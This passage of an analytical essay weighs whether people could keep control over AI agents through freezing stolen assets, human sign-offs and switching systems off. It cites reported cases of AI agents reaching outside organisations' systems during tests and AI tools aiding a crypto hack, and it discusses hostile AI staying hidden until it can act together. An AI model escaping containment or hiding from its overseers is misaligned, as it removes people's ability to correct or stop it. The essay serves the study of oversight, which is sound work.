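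Freezing may also get faster. TRM Labs runs a network of more than 30 exchanges and other crypto businesses that automatically warns members when stolen coins arrive. The company says this takes minutes instead of days. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if such systems raised the frozen share well above Binance's 45% in cases where the thieves held similar coins. An AI system that kept large assets for a year after the authorities had identified them, with no state or human owner to protect it, would be evidence against their view.

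### How much people still approve

An attacker does not need to get past a human sign-off that an organisation has already removed. The clearest example is the internal AI tool that helped the thieves reach Binance's wallet systems. A security expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* argues that the company's AI tools became part of the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that narrower access would have made the tool less useful to the thieves, but the world's largest crypto exchange had good reason to limit access and its controls still failed.

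There seems to be no reliable figure for how much approval authority companies and agencies have given AI agents. The best evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding tool let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, apparently because they had switched from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. That approach is safer for a program that can be corrected than for a payment that cannot be reversed.

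The same change is reaching payments. In March 2026 Trust Wallet, a company owned by Binance's founder, launched software that lets AI agents make crypto transactions on more than 25 blockchains within rules the user sets, according to OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026). The user approves a rule once, and the software applies it to every later payment. The fund whose automated sale helped set off the flash crash had also approved a rule rather than each trade.

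Officials' sign-offs already involve less scrutiny than they appear to. If officials spent ten seconds on each of the nearly 1.3 billion payments that the US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes in a year, it would take about 1,800 people working full time. In practice they often approve whole files that software has assembled. Certifying officers are personally liable for mistakes, which at least gives them a reason to look closely. Nobody can hold an AI agent liable in the same way, so this protection would depend on keeping a person responsible for what the agent does.

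Writers who expect a handover have their strongest case here, because the obstacles that stopped outsiders do little against someone whose orders officials already accept. In 2025 the people who changed American government spending most had the authority to cancel contracts and dismiss staff. Davidson and colleagues worry about what such people could do if they no longer needed staff to cooperate.

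An organisation can test whether its sign-offs still work by mixing deliberately wrong proposals with the agent's real ones and counting how many its reviewers reject. People are still deciding if reviewers catch most of them, but if nearly all pass, whoever controls the agent controls the outcome, whatever the rules say about who signs. A better test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is whether a ministry can still do its work when somebody turns the agent off. Costa Rica's customs officers were able to go back to paper in 2022 because they knew how to clear a shipment themselves.

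### Switching it off in time

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off a customer, which nobody could do to a human hacker's skills. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign after finding them. The attack Google reported combined commercial models with models running on computers the attackers controlled, and no company can switch those models off remotely. In tests in 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI reached the systems of outside organisations, and the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

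Some operators have switched off their own services. Boltz, which lets people exchange bitcoin between networks, suspended its exchange service indefinitely in August 2026 because AI-assisted attackers were finding flaws faster than it could repair them, according to OECD's *Boltz Suspends Bitcoin Swap Services After AI-Assisted Cyber Attacks* (2026). Its users kept their money. The decision to shut down would be much harder for a bank, a port, or a government considering whether to cut off a country's internet.

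Karnofsky doubts that people would act in time. He expects some warning signs, but compares hostile AI systems to rebels who mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks until they can act together. By then the AI systems might have servers in many places under many names. This would require a very large number of systems to stay hidden for a long time, and no known attack comes close to that.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in small cut-offs close to where the damage would happen. The five-second pause in trading during the flash crash was one such cut-off, and nobody had to recognise the danger or weigh the downsides of stopping. But somebody has to install such a cut-off beforehand, and Knight Capital had no effective one.

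Drills would show how far organisations can rely on cut-offs. If banks, cloud companies and ministries regularly disconnected their AI agents for a day and kept working, there would be good reason to think they could do it in an emergency. It would be evidence against this if an organisation knew an agent was acting against its instructions but left it running for weeks because it could not manage without it.
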